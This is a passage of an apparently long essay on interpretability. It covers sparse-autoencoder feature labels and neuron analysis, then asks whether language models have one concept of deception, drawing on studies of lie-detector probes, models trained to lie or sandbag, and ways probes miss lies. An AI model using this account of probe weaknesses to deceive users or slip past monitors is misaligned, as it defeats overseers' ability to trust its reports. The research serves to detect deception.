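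f = max(0, W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

The first step takes the activations *h* and works out how strongly each feature in the dictionary fires, turning negative results into zero. The second step multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds everything up to give *ĥ*, the rebuilt activations. Training adjusts the *W*s and *b*s to make this total as small as possible:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·S(f)

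The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, where *S(f)* is commonly the sum of the features' strengths and λ sets the penalty's weight. A larger λ makes fewer features fire but increases the reconstruction error.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and a passage about an overdose produces (3, 4). The dictionary contains a "medicine" feature with direction (1, 0), a "danger" feature with direction (0, 1) and an "overdose" feature with direction (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activations exactly from medicine at strength 3 and danger at strength 4, or from overdose alone at strength 5. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single feature. Training therefore favours using "overdose" alone, which leaves the danger feature inactive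 even though the passage is about something dangerous.

### From the strongest examples to a label

A dictionary can contain millions of features, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels. To score a label, they have a model use it to predict how strongly the feature will fire on other passages, then compute the correlation between the predictions and the real activations. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) points out that labels written this way depend only on what makes a feature fire, not on what the feature does to the model's output.

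The passages that activate a feature most strongly can be a poor guide to the rest. Suppose a feature fires on 10,000 passages. The labeler reads the top 20, finds that they all describe someone being poisoned, and writes "poisoning". The other passages are mostly about cleaning products, mushrooms and medicines, and nobody in them is harmed.

| Strength of the feature | Passages | About poisoning |
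|---|---|---|
| Above 8 | 100 | 98 |
| 4 to 8 | 900 | 450 |
| Below 4 | 9,000 | 952 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,500 |

Two measures describe how well the label fits. Precision is the share of the feature's firings that match the label, here 1,500 out of 10,000, or 15%. Recall is the share of all matching passages on which the feature fires. If the million passages include 2,000 about poisoning, recall is 75%. If only firings above 8 are counted, precision is 98% and recall is about 5%.

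A label can also be too broad. If the label-writer had chosen "harm", and 30,000 of the million passages were about harm of some kind, recall would be 1,500 out of 30,000, or 5%. Recall measures how much of a concept one feature covers. Other features may fire on frauds, stabbings and embarrassing photographs, so a recall of 5% doesn't show that the model fails to represent the other 95% of harms.

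### Coffee and coffins

Ronge and colleagues tested labels that OpenAI's o4-mini had written for features in Llama 3.1 8B. They used ready-made autoencoders for all 32 of the model's layers, each with about 32,000 features. They began with a feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", whose behaviour matched its label. It fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and fired more strongly the more closely a sentence related to coffee. When they amplified it, the model's stated favourite drink changed from a margarita to coffee.

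Another feature, in layer 29, was labelled "references to coffee" but also fired on "coffin", so it seems to respond to the letters "coff". The researchers gave the model the start of a sentence about a funeral at which five people lowered something. The model normally continued with a coffin, but when they suppressed the feature, it used words like "casket" instead. Similarly, a feature labelled with the word "Morocco" also fired on "morsel" and "morals".

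Ronge and colleagues take Freiesleben's two criteria, coactivation and functional role, as their working definition. The "coff" feature could arguably meet both for coffee, even though it also fires on coffins. Its recall may be fine, but its precision is poor. The funeral sentence also shows how little a feature can have to do with a concept, since the model lost a word but could still identify what people lower into a grave.

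Some of the other failures matter more for safety. A feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" didn't fire on the word "coffee" alone, but fired on "cup of poison". Another, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, also fired on a photographer's exposure settings. When the researchers suppressed it, the model stopped using the word "exposure" in advice about photography, and its advice about chemical experiments no longer mentioned protective glasses. A third feature, supposedly about climate change, fired on more than 96% of all tokens. Even if one token in a hundred concerned climate change, the label's precision would be at most about 1%.

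Ronge and colleagues don't report how often labels fail. They chose their examples and say they lacked the resources for a representative sample. They argue that a few easily found failures are already worrying if people want to rely on labels where safety is at stake. That is reasonable, but we can't tell from these examples whether a label picked at random is probably right.

They also made a more systematic comparison, using five features in layer 18 with labels about coffee, including one for cafés and coffee culture and one for coffee's cultural significance. For each label, they chose ten terms that should suit it better than the other labels, such as "WiFi" for the café feature. The feature with the matching label responded most in only two of the five groups, so the features mostly didn't draw the distinctions that their labels did.

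None of this shows that Llama has a partial concept of coffee, because a bad label is the labeler's mistake about the model. The "coff" feature alone would be a very poor concept of coffee, but the model also has the layer 18 feature, which works in three languages.

### Is the concept in pieces, or did the tool cut it up?

The number of features found for a concept depends heavily on the size of the dictionary. Ronge and colleagues describe how Anthropic's researchers found one feature for San Francisco with a dictionary of a million features, two with four million and eleven with 34 million. This is called feature splitting. The language model was the same each time, so we can't use the count to judge how unified its concept of San Francisco is. For the same reason, five coffee features in one layer don't show that the model's concept of coffee is a patchwork.

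Splitting shows that the activations contain the finer distinctions, because otherwise the autoencoder couldn't have found them. It would be evidence of a patchwork only if the pieces also worked separately. A researcher who found one feature for poisoned pets and another for poisoned people could suppress the pet feature and see whether the model still inferred that a poisoned person needs an antidote. If its inferences about people didn't change, and no shared part turned up elsewhere, the patchwork would probably be in the model.

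Feature absorption is harder to spot. It happens when a general feature fails to activate on a case because a more specific feature activates instead, as in the overdose example. A researcher might label a feature "danger" because it activates on knives, fires and floods, then discover that it misses every overdose. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent overdoses as dangerous, when the sparsity penalty caused the gap. The second activation, which carries danger in this example, was 4 all along, so a probe that measures the activations along the danger direction would reveal the missing information.

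Feature absorption produces results that look exactly like partial possession of a concept, because the feature fires on most cases but strangely fails on one kind. A feature's failure to fire on some cases is weak evidence that the model lacks part of the concept, unless the model's behaviour also fails on those cases.

Researchers had hoped to find the right features by training a large enough dictionary. Leask and colleagues call a set of features "canonical" if it is unique and complete and its features can't be divided further. They tested whether larger dictionaries produce such a set, mainly on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, using eight autoencoders with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features.

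Researchers tested whether small autoencoders miss features by moving features into them from larger ones. If the smaller autoencoder then rebuilt the activations better, the new feature had added information it lacked. If it rebuilt them worse, the feature had duplicated something already there. The researchers found many features of both kinds, so the small autoencoders' dictionaries of features were incomplete. Someone who searches a small dictionary for a deception feature and finds none has therefore learned little about whether the model represents deception.

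Leask and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, to see whether features were made of simpler ones. A feature for Einstein split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. They explain this with an example of coloured shapes. Three colours and three shapes need six features, and two of them fire for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, so only one fires. The sparsity penalty therefore favours combining "blue" and "square" into one feature when the dictionary is large enough, even if the network handles them separately.

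This is again a fact about the tool, since GPT-2 was the same under every dictionary. But it weakens arguments about possession that rest on whether the model has a feature for a concept. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. If they are right, the answer to "does the model have a feature for harm?" may differ between autoencoders. Whether the model can tell who would get hurt doesn't depend on which dictionary is used.

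A list of features may also leave out how they fit together. Listing "dog", "child" and "harm" doesn't show whether the dog harmed the child or the child harmed the dog. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that networks store pairs of a role and whatever fills it, such as "attacker: dog" and "victim: child". They fitted formulas based on such pairs to models' activations for simple sentences like "the actor will see the chef". The formulas accounted for over 90% of the variation in activations in models built to represent whole sentences and over 60% in ordinary language models. The sentences all had the same structure, so it is unclear how far this result extends. But if models do store roles and fillers, an autoencoder that lists "dog as attacker" and "dog as victim" as two unrelated features leaves out the filler they share, "dog".

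Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break models down into interpretable components. It now prioritizes work that can help with safety within about 18 months, including investigations of why models misbehave (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

### Neurons with one main job

Sparse autoencoders became popular because single neurons looked too confusing to study. Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that the field had misread such cases. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article about the essay, Cammarata thinks this neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

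Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, and his colleagues ran preliminary checks on Qwen3-32B, an open language model. They treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. They estimate that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Jobs that look unrelated are often connected by how the neuron developed. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

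Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation one considers. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings.

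In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published a more technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in which AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. Given a description, another model could distinguish with 95% accuracy between random text and passages that made the neuron fire. Random text is an easy comparison, as it was for harm probes. The description "coffee" for the "coff" feature would probably pass this test too, because the word "coffin" rarely appears in random text.

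Another of their results better answers worries about precision. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations across most of the model's neurons, its average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In the invented poisoning example, the 9,000 weak firings caused most of the loss of precision. If weak firings hardly affect what a model writes, it may be fairer to judge the label by the strong ones. But the average error on ordinary text could stay nearly the same even if the model got much worse at something rare, such as noticing a disguised request for a poison.

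Anthropic's researchers also found neurons tidier than expected when they looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model towards "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. The neuron responds to unrelated inputs but has the same effect on the output in both cases. Its automatic label, which is based on its inputs, doesn't mention John.

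These findings are evidence against the idea that labels are hopeless, and they suggest that some bad labels come from looking only at inputs. They are much weaker evidence about whether a model has a concept. A neuron that mainly responds to the word "poison" is clean, but it could be all that Model A has. The "John" neuron likewise encodes nothing about the apostle. A clean neuron has steady content, but that content may be only a word, a spelling or a very small part of a concept.

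A model could also have a rich concept without any single neuron for it. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that those neurons generally represent things related to the fact. The concept of harm might similarly depend on separate neurons for injuries, victims, poisons and consent. To tell whether the model has mastered the concept, we would need to know whether those neurons work together when the model decides what to do.

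*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. Across Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every one had a correct label, nobody could read them all. The post doesn't test the 90% estimate itself.

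In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons partly by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So the descriptions were informative, but a trained classifier is still the better choice for someone who only wants to catch harmful text.

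### When a strong activation means confidence

Even a correct label leaves open what it means for a feature to fire strongly. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, offer a precise answer. They assume that a text arises from hidden variables such as its topic, its tense or its sentiment, and they call these variables concepts. They then prove that, under certain conditions, the activations of a model trained to predict the next token are approximately a mixture of log-probabilities:

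h ≈ A·[log p(z₁|x), log p(z₂|x), …] + b

In this formula, *p(z₁|x)* is the probability that a concept takes a particular value given the text *x*, such as the probability that a request is harmful. The matrix *A* mixes the log-probabilities together. The method tries to undo the mixing and recover each log-probability.

In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, a value of zero means that the feature is absent. On this account, the value is the natural logarithm of a probability, so zero means certainty. A 99% probability of harm gives −0.01, a 60% probability gives −0.51, and a 1% probability gives −4.61. Liu and colleagues therefore apply the sparsity penalty after converting the values back to probabilities.

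If the theory is right, the value for a concept measures the model's confidence that the concept applies, which is one of the quantities people confuse with mastery. Burge's patient could have been 99% sure that he had arthritis in his thigh, even though arthritis affects only joints. The theory can't account for this kind of mistake because it treats concepts as fixed parts of how people produce text and lets the model be unsure only about which ones apply.

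The theorem requires the text to leave almost no doubt about which concepts apply, a condition that also fits harm badly. For example, a reader can't tell from a question about getting into a locked car whether the person asking owns it. The other conditions are that the possible next tokens are varied enough and that swapping one for another changes the likely concepts only slightly. Liu and colleagues report that their method did better than sparse autoencoders on several families of models, which is some evidence that the approximation is useful even where the conditions don't strictly hold.

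In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) give meaning only to how a score changes, not to its size. In their view, if enlarging an apple in a picture lowers a model's score for "size", the score doesn't represent what we mean by size, whatever its starting value. The same test would work for a feature labelled "harm". A researcher could raise the dose of a drug in a request from safe to fatal and check that the feature rises, or add that the victim has already taken the antidote and check that it falls. These edits test the label much more severely than another thousand passages about poison would, because they barely change the vocabulary.

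### How well people name features

People don't necessarily name features well either. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, analysed answers from 377 participants about features that sparse autoencoders had found in six image models. They showed participants nine pictures on which a feature fired strongly, with the relevant areas marked, and an artificial image designed to activate it. Some participants then clicked where they thought the feature would fire in a new picture. Others described it in a few words and rated their confidence.

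Earlier studies asked people to choose which of two pictures would activate a feature. Colin and colleagues repeated that task with example pictures that carried almost no information about the feature. For one model, participants still chose correctly 60% of the time, apparently by working out what the feature wasn't. Two-choice tests of labels can therefore make people seem to understand a feature when they don't.

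In the new tasks, people clicked fairly accurately. The typical score for a model was between 71 and 86, where 50 is chance. Their descriptions were less convincing. A separate model scored how well each description matched the pictures. Typical scores were between 0.253 and 0.274, compared with 0.19 for descriptions of unrelated features and a maximum of about 0.35. These scores suggest that many names were only roughly right, though they can't be converted into a percentage of correct names.

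Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their results. They felt most confident about the features of DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, but it ranked last on the clicking task and on agreement between participants. A feature may track something definite that people have no word for, and they will tend to give it the nearest familiar name. These results therefore don't show that DINOv2's own categories are confused or partial.

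### Building the labels in

One way to avoid guessing is to choose the labels before training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model that learned over 33,000 named concepts along with its ordinary task. The researchers extracted the concepts from millions of documents, then trained a program to mark which ones occurred in each chunk of text. One part of the model predicts those marks, and its output feeds directly into the choice of words, so anyone can calculate how much each concept contributed to a word.

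Steerling-8B still came within about 10% of the average scores of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Its labels also have an advantage over those of a sparse autoencoder, because training pushes each unit towards its label, whereas people have to find labels that fit a sparse autoencoder's features after training.

But the unit learns whatever the labelling program marked. If the program marks a chunk as about poisoning whenever it contains the word "poison", the unit will learn to do the same, and its precision and recall will look excellent against the program's own marks. A built-in label also determines only where the concept enters the output. The model's ability to infer that the dog's owner would object, or that an antidote would help, may depend on the many earlier layers, which have no labels. Some of Steerling-8B's output also bypasses the named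 concepts, so a developer who switches off "poisoning" can't assume that the model has stopped using information about poison.

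## Do language models have a single concept of deception?

An AI agent runs a company's software tests, and they fail. The table shows four things it might then write.

| What the agent writes | Does it believe what it writes? | Is it true? | Does it want the user to believe something it takes to be false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lie: "The tests passed" | No | No | Yes |
| A mistake: "The tests passed", after misreading the log | Yes | No | No |
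| A misleading truth: "I ran every test this morning" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fiction: a story in which an engineer says "The tests passed" | No | No | No |

Only the lie and the misleading truth are deceptive, because only they are meant to give the user a false belief. So whether the agent deceives its user depends on what it believes, what it says and what it wants the user to believe.

*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) illustrates misleading truths with the court case *Bronston v. United States*. An examiner asked Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he answered that his company had once had one in Zurich. This was true, but it falsely suggested that he had never had personal Swiss accounts.

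Researchers disagree about whether models have beliefs and intentions. To avoid assuming that models have either, Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, counts a system's behaviour as deceptive if it causes false beliefs and happens because those false beliefs serve the system's goals. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that definitions based on behaviour don't reliably separate deception from error, or specify what researchers should look for inside a model.

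### Deception as a subject and as a state

A model that explains how the wolf fooled Little Red Riding Hood is representing deception as a subject. A model that tells its user that failed tests passed is in a deceiving state if it represents the tests as having failed and has the goal of misleading the user. Either can occur without the other. For example, a detective who never lies needs the concept of deception every day, and an opossum that plays dead can fool a predator without having the concept.

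To have the concept of deception, a model must be able to recognise deception and work out who would be misled and about what. But researchers build most deception probes to detect the state a model is in when it deceives. A model could have a single concept of deception even if those states had nothing in common. A woman's brain may do different things when she bluffs at poker and when she praises a friend's terrible cooking, yet she can see that both are deceptive.

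What a detector tracks depends on how researchers made it:

- A sparse autoencoder feature usually gets the label "deception" from the texts on which it fires, so the label is evidence, at most, that it tracks the subject.
- A truth probe learns from true and false statements, so it tracks something about the statement.
- An instruction probe learns from answers that follow an instruction to be honest or deceptive, so it tracks something about the instruction.
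- A follow-up probe reads the activations after a question about the model's last answer. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used "Did you respond truthfully?" The model is then processing deception as a subject, with its own answer as the example.

### Probes for truth

Early lie detectors for language models were mostly truth probes, and some of them did badly on negated sentences. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested whether more training data would help probes classify negated scientific statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". When they added the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy rose from 37–41% to only 53–60%, depending on the layer.

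The probes had apparently learned a property that coincided with truth in the training data, such as "true and contains no negation". Researchers can't rule out every such property, because they can only train on statements whose truth they are sure of.

A method that needs no labels had the same problem. It trains a probe on the activations to give opposite answers for a statement and its negation, but a probe can do that just by detecting the word "not". In one test, plain statements scored 0.97 on average and negated ones 0.04, but accuracy was about 55%.

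*Truth is Universal* later reported 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies. According to Jayabahu's (2026) account of that work in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a direction learned only from plain statements mixes truth with whether a sentence is negated, and including negated statements in the training data separates the two. The negation failures are therefore better evidence about the data used to learn the direction than about what the models represent.

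Even a perfect truth probe would miss misleading truths. Berger tested probes on 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading truth. For example, one misleading answer about Broadcom's industry was that the company originally made LEDs. In three models, probes trained on isolated statements flagged 79–84% of the lies but only 47–57% of the misleading truths, and they also flagged 18–28% of the honest answers.

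When Berger trained and tested the probes on answers that followed a question, they flagged 64–82% of the misleading truths and fewer honest answers. Berger suggests that the probes may have detected deceptiveness as well as falsity. But several of the misleading answers didn't address the question. One answered a question about what hippos eat by saying that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. A probe could flag that answer just for being off topic. Berger also wrote the answers in advance and ran them through the models, so no model was trying to deceive anyone when the probes read its activations.

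### One probe or many?

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a single instruction probe can detect different kinds of deception. To train the standard probe, researchers present a statement, such as one about blue whales, as the model's own answer. They present it once after telling the model to pretend to be an honest person, and once after telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learns to distinguish which instruction the model received. The researchers leave out the last five tokens of the answer so that the probe can't simply learn whether the statement is true.

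Natarajan and colleagues then trained probes for 16 types of deception from a list published in 1991, including white lies, bluffs, concealment, forgery and overt lies. For evasion, the honest instruction was to answer directly, and the dishonest one was to deflect or change the subject without outright lying.

They tested the probes on ten sets of answers from Google's Gemma 2 9B. In some sets, the model lied under pressure, for example while playing a company's spokesperson. In others, it deliberately did badly on a test, wrote disinformation or tried to convince someone of a falsehood.

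| Probe | Mean AUC on the ten test sets |
|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best type-specific probe for each test set, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

Choosing a probe after seeing the results favours probes that scored well by chance, so 0.797 is an overestimate. But luck doesn't explain all of the advantage, because the probe that scored best on half of a test set also scored best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

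Natarajan and colleagues also wrote new test sets for the 16 types, to see whether each probe did best on its own type. The matching probe ranked in the top three for only 8 types. Chance would give about 3, so the probes were somewhat specialised. But many of them did well on evasion, hoaxes and forgery, whatever their own type. Natarajan and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes partly detect a shared signal of deceptive intent.

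Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, statements, layers and tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC, while the layer and the statements explained less than 3% each. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. They conclude that the probes detect the intent to deceive, because changing the subject matter made so little difference. But these percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. A model told to deceive also doesn't necessarily intend to, especially when the researchers supply the answer.

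Another reason for doubt is that the groups formed by the probes' scores may reflect the wording of the instructions as much as real differences between kinds of deception. The probes for forgery and counterfeiting were in different groups, although one instruction was to fabricate evidence and the other to make up fake sources. The probes for evasion and exaggeration were in the same group.

The standard probe often flagged harmless fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer from a model whose prompt cast it as a Boeing spokesperson and encouraged it to play down safety problems. In cases like these, the probe may be responding to a situation that involves deception, whatever the model says.

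Probes trained on examples from the same test set they were scored on reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten test sets. The activations therefore differed between honest and dishonest answers in nearly every test set, but not necessarily because of deception. Harm probes also scored nearly perfectly on familiar datasets but failed on new ones.

### What a score near zero means

On one test set, in which the model lied under pressure about things it knew, the standard probe's AUC was 0.374, meaning it usually ranked the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. Jayabahu shows that a probe can score far lower than this while the truth is still easy to read, so such a score doesn't establish that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

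Jayabahu used a game in which the model's instructions contain a secret number, as in "The access flag is currently set to 1." A user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the number. The model is supposed to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite.

| Who asks | Secret number | Answer the game requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

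Suppose a researcher trains a probe for the secret number on conversations with allies, where the model is honest. In those rows, the secret number and the required answer are always the same, so nothing in the training data determines which of them the probe learns. With rivals, they are always opposite. A probe that learned the required answer will get every secret number backwards:

AUC for the secret number + AUC for the required answer = 1

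Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. A probe for the secret number, trained only on allies, had an AUC of 0.006 when tested on rivals. A probe trained on both had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the number.

The ambiguity also appeared in a Llama model that Jayabahu instructed to deceive rivals. Two probes classified every conversation with allies correctly, but on the same set of conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Testing the probes on additional honest conversations therefore couldn't have shown which one to trust.

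The experiment has limits. The probe trained on both kinds of conversation had about twice as many examples, including labelled lies, which a developer may not have. The prompt also stated the number, so the probe may have read a leftover copy of it. In another version, the model had to work out the number by comparing two quantities. A probe could then read the number only in later layers, which makes simple copying less likely, but no model in that version lied reliably.

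The perfect score also doesn't show that the model used the information. Pushing the reward-trained model's activations along the probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. Jayabahu claims only that a score below 0.5 can't show on its own that a model has lost information about what is true, not that the same ambiguity caused the low score of 0.374.

### When a lie and an honest answer use the same words

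A model that writes "I do not know the answer" is lying only if it knows the answer. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) uses this to test whether detectors respond to more than wording. Its examples come from a benchmark in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they can answer in other conditions.

Researchers first had Llama 3.3 70B play deceptive and honest characters, then found a direction for deception by subtracting its average activations for the honest characters from those for the deceptive ones. One such direction, based on characters who pretended not to know things, flagged 88% of the lies but also 95% of the honest denials of knowledge. It flagged almost none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge, so it was mainly detecting denials.

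The researchers then kept only the replies that used the same sentence, 78 of them lies and 112 honest. On these replies, the three main role-play directions had AUCs of 0.71 to 0.72. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, but 2.5% of random directions scored at least 0.733.

A direction for knowledge did better. The researchers found it by putting the same denial in the model's reply to 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could, and comparing the activations. On the identical replies, the direction's AUC was 0.793 in Llama and 0.840 in a Mistral model, clearly higher than for random directions. Its AUC was only slightly higher than theirs in a Qwen model, and it failed in a Gemma model, for which there were only 34 lies. In Mistral, one role-play direction also beat the random ones. The lies and honest denials were replies to different questions, so the knowledge direction may partly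 have detected the topic.

If the result holds, the model's knowledge of the answer can be detected separately from its denial. An honest model may know the answer, or may deny knowing it because it doesn't. A lie of this kind could arise from knowledge and denial together, without any internal state that occurs only in lies.

### Signs of a shared signal

Other results look more favourable to a single signal. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a probe on lies about geography, and it detected lies about science and history perfectly. A probe trained on English lies also worked in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Probes transferred between model families with a mean AUC of 0.933, which fell to 0.821 when the method of prompting the lies also changed.

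But as Nyoma points out, all the lies in the cross-topic test came from the same role-play prompt, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. A probe that recognised the role-play would transfer perfectly without detecting deception. Adding the direction to honest runs produced incoherent text instead of lies, and subtracting it from deceptive runs didn't make the model tell the truth.

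In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked models to argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Probes could barely tell the two kinds of argument apart in models with 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70–80% accuracy in models with at least 7 billion and over 90% in a version trained for reasoning. Larger models may represent deception more clearly, or they may have produced clearer examples because they followed the instruction to argue for a wrong answer more often. Boxo and colleagues doubt that writing an incorrect argument on request is true deception.

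They also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained another probe on what was left. They could repeat this about 20 times in a model with 3 billion parameters, and nearly 100 times in some larger ones, before new probes did no better than chance. This doesn't necessarily mean that the larger models have 100 separate pieces of a concept.

However, probes can find several directions where there is only one difference. Suppose deceptive arguments raise one activation by 3 and another by 4, and the first probe reads only the first activation. Removing its direction leaves the difference of 4, which the next probe can find. The researchers would count two directions, even though deception moves the activations in only one direction, (3, 4).

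Results on models trained to lie are mixed. *Telling FIBS* reports AUCs of at least 0.98 for politically motivated falsehoods in all but the smallest model. Its probes also reached AUCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of eight models that denied having a hidden goal. But each of the eight had its own probe, so these results don't show that the models shared a direction. One probe caught 94% of false denials in conversations on a paid service but only 2% in conversations on the free one.

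*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four kinds of lie detector on 31 models and found that all four worked better on more capable models when prompts induced the lies. On 13 models trained to lie, the detectors that used activations or word probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the model's written reasoning still worked well, partly because the researchers had used that same reasoning to verify what the models believed.

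### Is the model deceiving anyone?

All these scores depend on researchers having labelled the model's behaviour correctly. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers often can't be sure the labels are correct. They focus on strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

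They distinguish this from simpler behaviour. A stick insect fools predators just by looking like a twig. A dog may whine at the door because whining has got it outside to play before, without any thought about what its owner believes. If the owner is clearly sceptical and the dog keeps whining anyway, it is probably following a habit. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably more like the dog than the poker player.

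Role-play makes deception harder to label. Five of the ten test sets that Natarajan and colleagues used come from MASK, a benchmark that gives models reasons to lie. One of its prompts casts the model as a secret service agent who is concealing a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions, describing how it snapped to attention. After MASK prompts, the model nearly always dropped the character when the researchers said it could stop. It may have been writing fiction without intending to deceive anyone.

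A prompt may also change what the model believes. When researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. If Gemini believed them, its claim to be Qwen was a mistake rather than a lie.

In another test, the prompt included a claim that a correct answer about viruses would help someone build a biological weapon, and an instruction to reply with only a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter followed by an explanation that the error was deliberate, which is unusual for deception.

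With labels like these, a probe could get a low score even when it is right. Smith and colleagues also question whether deceptive behaviour must have a common internal cause. A chess program may often play a particular kind of attack without any component for that attack, because each move comes from its general search. A model might likewise deceive people in many situations without any internal state common to them all. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* treats the connection between descriptions such as "it is deceiving the user" and a model's internal variables as an open problem.

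### Three explanations

The model's concept may be fragmentary. For example, it might use unrelated mechanisms to recognise forged evidence and flattery, and so fail to represent what they have in common. The advantage of type-specific probes is some evidence for this, but it was modest and may partly reflect the wording of the instructions. More importantly, these studies mostly probed models that were lying or following instructions to lie. They rarely asked a model to work out who would be misled and about what, which would reveal gaps in its concept.

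Deception may also be a loose family of things, for people as well as models, which would explain why no single probe works everywhere. The 1991 list includes forging evidence, sparing someone's feelings and changing the subject, and people could reasonably disagree about whether changing the subject is deceptive. Dung describes deception in models along several dimensions, which suits a varied phenomenon. But a person can see that a forger and a poker player both want someone to believe something false. Variety doesn't prevent people from having one concept of deception, so it needn't prevent models from having one either.

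Or the probes may be confounded, responding to something that accompanies deception in their training data. This explanation has the most direct support. Researchers have found probes that track negation and the wording of a denial, and in Jayabahu's game, changing the training data reversed a probe's failure. Confounding also makes some of the successes less impressive, such as the perfect transfer between topics when every lie used the same kind of prompt. But nobody has shown that confounding caused the poor results on the 13 models trained to lie, and finding a fault in a probe doesn't show that the model has a unified concept.

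Confounding best explains many of the failures so far. Deception also takes many forms, which is a separate reason not to expect a single deceiving state. The evidence that models have only a fragmentary concept of deception is weak, mainly because few of these experiments tested the concept.

### An experiment to tell them apart

A better experiment would use the same words for deceptive and honest answers and test the model's understanding as well as its behaviour. Suppose the agent always writes "I ran every test this morning" when its user asks whether the software is ready, and the researchers vary only what happened earlier.

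| | User hasn't seen the results | User has seen the results |
|---|---|---|
| Tests failed | Misleading | Can't mislead the user about the results |
| Tests passed | Honest | Honest |

A probe that responds only to failed tests will raise a false alarm when the user has already seen the results, and one that responds only to the user's ignorance will do so when the tests passed. A probe has to combine the two signals to get all four cases right.

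The researchers should also let the agent write its own answer. If the agent leaves out the failure only when the user hasn't seen the results, it is adjusting to what the user believes. If it leaves out the failure either way, it may just have a habit of omitting bad news, and the researchers shouldn't call this strategic deception.

Researchers could build similar sets of scenarios for lies, bluffs and forged sources, then train a probe on three kinds of deception and test it on the fourth. They could also turn the scenarios into stories about two people and ask both the model and human participants who would be misled and about what. The explanations predict different results.

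| Explanation | Probe on a new kind of deception | Model's answers about the stories | People's answers about the stories |
|---|---|---|---|
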